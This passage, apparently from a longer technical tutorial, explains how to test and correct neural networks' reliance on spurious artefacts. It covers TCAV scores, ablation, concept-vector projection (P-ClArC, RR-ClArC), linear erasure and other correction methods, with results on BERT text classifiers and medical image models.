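Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect on CivilComments, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are arguably good evidence of toxicity, so even after the test shows that a model uses a pattern, a person still has to decide whether the model should use it.

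### The sentiment task

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a task where they expected to find no exploited patterns. They trained BERT to classify film reviews in two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, as positive or negative. The search found words such as "terrible" and "superb", which had average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. BERT exploited none of them, and the average changes were only −0.3 and −0.7 points.

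The result shows that BERT did not depend on particular words such as "terrible" beyond the sentiment they expressed, which is what one would want from valid evidence. BERT may still use the word "terrible", because the edits had to keep the review negative and so could replace it with another negative expression. The experiment used one model and one training run.

It also shows that skipping the test can lead to a large drop in accuracy. When the eight IMDB patterns were treated as artefacts, retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups barely changed its accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%, but erasing the corresponding directions from its activations lowered accuracy to 72.2%.

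### TCAV scores

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how the output responds to a direction inside the network. For an image $x$ and a CAV $h$, the sensitivity is the slope of the class score along the direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a \tilde f(a_l(x))\cdot h$$

The TCAV score is the share of images whose sensitivity is positive. Pahde and colleagues compute it on the set $X_b$ of images with the artefact:

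$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_b : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_b|},\qquad \Delta\text{TCAV} = |\text{TCAV}-0.5|$$

Suppose the direction represents band-aids and the class is "benign". If moving along the direction would raise the "benign" score on 84 of 100 images, TCAV is 0.84 and its distance from 0.5 is 0.34. If it would raise the score on only 16, TCAV is 0.16 and the distance is the same, but moving toward band-aids usually lowers the score. At a distance of zero, moving along the direction raises the score as often as it lowers it.

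The TCAV score uses only the sign of each slope, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 10. If the rest of the network is linear, as it is after the last hidden layer of many classifiers, the slope is the same for every image, and TCAV is 0 or 1 even when the effect is tiny. A direction that strongly raises the class score on half of the images and strongly lowers it on the other half has a TCAV score of 0.5, and so a distance of zero.

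The heart recordings show that a small distance can be misleading. The uncorrected network's $\Delta$TCAV was only 0.06, although adding static noise caused false positives in 43% of cases. One possible reason is saturation, which would make the slopes close to zero and their signs meaningless.

A large distance doesn't prove that the network uses the artefact, because a CAV that points partly towards valid features also gives a high score when the network uses those features. Researchers can fit more CAVs to random divisions of the same images to see how large the distance is by chance. If it is often as large as the distance for the artefact, the result is uninformative.

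### Ablating the candidate

TCAV estimates the effect of a small change. Ablation removes the candidate completely, which makes it possible to measure how much of the artefact's effect depends on it. Let $x^+$ be the image $x$ with the artefact added, and let $m$ be the score of the class that goes with the artefact. The effect of insertion is

$$E = \operatorname{mean}\big[m(x^+) - m(x)\big]$$

Researchers measure this effect again with the candidate ablated and calculate the share that has disappeared:

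$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{ablated}}}{E}$$

If a band-aid normally raises the "benign" score by 4 but raises it by only 1 after ten neurons are ablated, the ablation has removed 75% of the effect.

Ablating any ten neurons might weaken the network's response to a band-aid, so the test should compare the ten candidates with random sets of ten neurons from the same layer. If 2 of 99 random sets remove at least as much of the effect as the candidates, the probability of such a result by chance is about (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%. The random neurons should also be about as active as the candidates. Otherwise, the candidates may remove more of the effect only because ablating highly active neurons disturbs the output more.

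The effect on individual groups shows whether the ablation was specific. If a network used band-aids as evidence for "benign", a good ablation should have these results:

- Accuracy rises on malignant lesions with a band-aid.
- Accuracy may fall on benign lesions with a band-aid, because the network has lost an easy clue.
- Accuracy stays about the same on lesions without a band-aid.

A drop in the third group is therefore a sign of damage, while a drop in the second may not be, and average accuracy can't distinguish between them.

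### Removing a direction by projection

To ablate a direction instead of a set of neurons, researchers can use projective class artefact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced. It gives every image the same value along the artefact's direction:

$$a' = a - h\,h^\top(a - z)$$

Here $h$ is a CAV of length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the artefact. If $h$ is (1, 0) and $z$ is (2, 5), an image with activations (6, 4) becomes (2, 4). The rest of the network then receives activations whose value along the artefact's direction is the average for images without the artefact. The method needs no further training, so if the network stops responding to the artefact, the edit must be the cause.

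P-ClArC also changes images that never contained the artefact, since their values along the direction vary too. Delzer and Bender point out that it applies the same projection to every class, including any for which the feature is valid evidence.

### How much valid signal a projection removes

Projecting out the artefact's direction also removes part of a valid signal if their directions overlap. If the cosine between the two directions is $c$, the valid signal keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length. Suppose the artefact lies along (1, 0) and irregular borders, a valid signal, lie along (0.5, 0.87). The cosine is 0.5, and projection changes the border signal to (0, 0.87), which is 87% of its original length.

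The effect on the prediction can be larger. If the later layers measure the border signal along its original direction, they now register only a fraction $1-c^2$ of it.

| Cosine | Length of valid signal left | Signal left along its original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% |

Projecting out an inaccurate CAV damages useful signals even when the true directions are at right angles. In the earlier example where clinicians mostly photographed melanomas with a ruler, the fitted CAV for rulers was (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). Projecting out this CAV leaves 62% of the ruler signal's length and removes 22% of the border signal's length. The network would still respond to rulers and would be worse at recognising melanoma.

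### Conditional projection and gradient penalties

Reactive P-ClArC (rP-ClArC) limits the damage by projecting only some images, such as those in which the CAV detects the artefact or those the network assigns to a particular class. Projected images still lose any overlapping valid signal, and the method leaves the artefact in place when the detector misses it.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) retrains the network instead. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

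$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a_l(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

The term in brackets is the sensitivity from TCAV, so training reduces the network's response to small changes along $h$. Researchers can restrict the penalty to the classes for which the feature is an artefact. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which has no effect if $\lambda$ is too low and makes the network unlearn valid features as well if it is too high.

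Unlike projection alone, retraining gives the network a chance to replace the artefact with valid evidence. RR-ClArC may therefore correct a network better, but it is a weaker test of the candidate direction. Training can change many weights at once, so an improvement doesn't show that the chosen direction caused the original errors.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure prevents a linear classifier from detecting the artefact in the edited activations by giving images with and without the artefact the same average activation. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of activations, so its average score is also the same for both groups. With the usual training losses, no linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the activations.

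Projecting along a pattern CAV already gives this result on the data used to fit it, because the pattern CAV is the difference between the two averages. Projecting along a classifier CAV generally leaves some of the difference between the groups. In the earlier skin tone example, it would leave 67%, because the classifier CAV was 42 degrees from the true direction.

Pahde and colleagues describe least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) as a closed-form method, meaning one that needs no iterative training, that changes the activations as little as possible. For a single artefact, the formula is

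$$a' = a - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\bar a)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\bar a$ is their overall average. The fraction estimates how much of the artefact an image contains, using the direction of a classifier CAV. The formula then subtracts that amount along the pattern CAV.

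In the skin tone example, rulers affected only the first neuron, while skin tone affected both. Projection sets the first neuron to a constant value, which deletes its information about skin tone as well as rulers. Linear erasure estimates skin tone from the second neuron and keeps the part of the first neuron's activation that this estimate predicts. If half of the images contain a ruler, the average squared change in the activations is 0.44 for linear erasure and 1.35 for projection onto the overall average.

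The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are usually not linear. In the earlier example of warm and cool scanner tints, tinted and untinted images have the same average activation. Linear erasure would therefore change nothing, and the next layer could still detect both tints.

The guarantee also does not ensure that valid information is kept, as the drop to 72.2% on IMDB showed. Erasing the directions of patterns that BERT did exploit lowered accuracy by about 15 points on MultiNLI, but raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4% on CivilComments.

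### Corrections on skin, endoscopy and chest images

Pahde and colleagues compared the three ClArC methods with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises a network for responding to pixels inside a mask that marks the artefact. The table gives the percentage accuracy of VGG16 networks. The uncorrected networks had the same kind of additional training without a penalty.

| Method | Skin, clean | Skin, circle | Endoscopy, clean | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest, clean | Chest, brightened |
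|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 25 | 97 | 67 | 83 | 53 |
| RRR | 82 | 73 | 97 | 96 | – | – |
| RR-ClArC | 82 | 64 | 96 | 95 | 83 | 82 |
| P-ClArC | 42 | 58 | 78 | 88 | 77 | 78 |
| rP-ClArC | 84 | 59 | 97 | 89 | 83 | 78 |

RRR worked best on the circle and the timestamp, which have clear outlines. It can't handle brightness, because there is no region to mark. For that artefact, RR-ClArC almost closed the gap between clean and brightened images.

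P-ClArC can cause serious collateral damage. It more than doubled accuracy on skin images with the circle but halved accuracy on clean ones. Applying the projection only when needed avoided nearly all of the damage to clean images. Accuracy on images with the circle stayed about the same, still far below the clean accuracy of 85%. The researchers attribute this gap to editing the network without training it, which doesn't let it learn an alternative to the artefact.

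RRR normally needs someone to draw the masks, but masks the researchers computed from a CAV worked almost as well. With the computed masks, accuracy on skin images with the circle was 70% to 73%, depending on how the researchers prepared them. These masks covered little more than the circle's edge, which was presumably enough because the network responded mainly to the edge.

P-ClArC reduced false positives on noisy heart recordings from 43% to 2% without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Yet $\Delta$TCAV rose from 0.06 to 0.10. By this measure, the network had become slightly more dependent on the noise, even though it had almost stopped reacting to it.

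The opposite happened with vision transformers. RR-ClArC lowered the average sensitivity along the CAV to 0.00 for all three image artefacts, but accuracy on images with the artefact rose only from 27% to 31% for the circle and from 25% to 31% for brightness, and stayed at 42% for the timestamp. The networks had stopped responding to the fitted direction but still relied on the artefact. RRR, which works on the pixels and doesn't need a CAV, raised accuracy to 59% for the circle and 54% for the timestamp.

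### Interpreting a successful or failed removal

If a training-free edit stops the network from responding to an inserted artefact, and random edits of the same size do not, the network was using information that the edit removed. The result applies to the images and form of artefact that the researchers tested. It doesn't show that the candidate encodes only the artefact. An edit that also deletes a valid feature can pass the same test, which is why accuracy on clean images matters.

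A failed removal is harder to interpret. In the transformers, the CAV may have pointed in the wrong direction and missed part of the change the artefact caused. To check this, researchers can train a new linear classifier on the edited activations. If it still detects the artefact, the edit was incomplete, and a pattern CAV or linear erasure may work better.

Ablating one neuron or attention head may also change nothing because others perform the same function. Researchers can then ablate the likely copies as a group. In a transformer, the residual stream can also carry information past the edited component, so researchers may need to edit several layers together.

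Correcting the use of one artefact can also leave the network relying on others. Pahde and colleagues found that their network used reflections, pen marks and rulers for one benign skin condition. If researchers correct only the use of pen marks, inserting pen marks no longer changes the prediction, but worst-group accuracy may stay low because the network can still rely on reflections and rulers. Repeating the search on the corrected network can reveal the remaining artefacts.

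Worst-group accuracy can stay low even when no artefact is left, because the network may never have learned enough valid features. Insertion tests would then show no effect for any known artefact. Choosing a different direction will not fix this, and the network needs further training on better data.

### Corrections with very few mismatched examples

The medical experiments had thousands of images and known artefacts. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under harder conditions, on the datasets that they had also used to test SpRAy. The smallest groups in most of these datasets had only eight training images. Two of the methods were P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The others work as follows:

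- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to groups with high losses.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates new training images to fill the small groups.

CFKD makes small, realistic changes to each image until the network changes its prediction. If the network relies on a watermark, the change that turns "not smiling" into "smiling" may be a bolder watermark. A teacher, who can be a human expert, then checks the new image. If the person in it still isn't smiling, the image is added to the training set with the label "not smiling". This gives the network examples in which the watermark and the label don't match, and the process can be repeated after retraining.

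All the methods except CFKD need group labels, so the researchers ran each one twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They conclude that needing labels is a serious obstacle in practice, because SpRAy often failed to produce usable ones. With suitable labels, the methods based on explanations generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. CFKD improved the networks most consistently.

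Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also devised CFKD and the image generator it uses, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The methods also have different resources. In experiments, an unbiased model can replace CFKD's human teacher and correctly label as many new images as the generator produces. DFR can use only the existing images, so if the smallest of four groups has eight images, its balanced training set contains only 32.

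Scarce data also make it hard to choose between corrected networks. The smallest groups had two validation images each, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one network is right on 70% of such cases and another on 50%, and their errors are independent, the better network scores higher on two images only 47% of the time. The two tie 36% of the time, and the worse network scores higher the remaining 17%. Delzer and Bender conclude that so few images make the choice of models and settings unreliable, including the layer for a projection and the strength of a penalty. Researchers can enlarge the small groups by inserting an artefact such as a watermark into more validation images. For a feature such as gender, they would have to collect new images or generate realistic ones.
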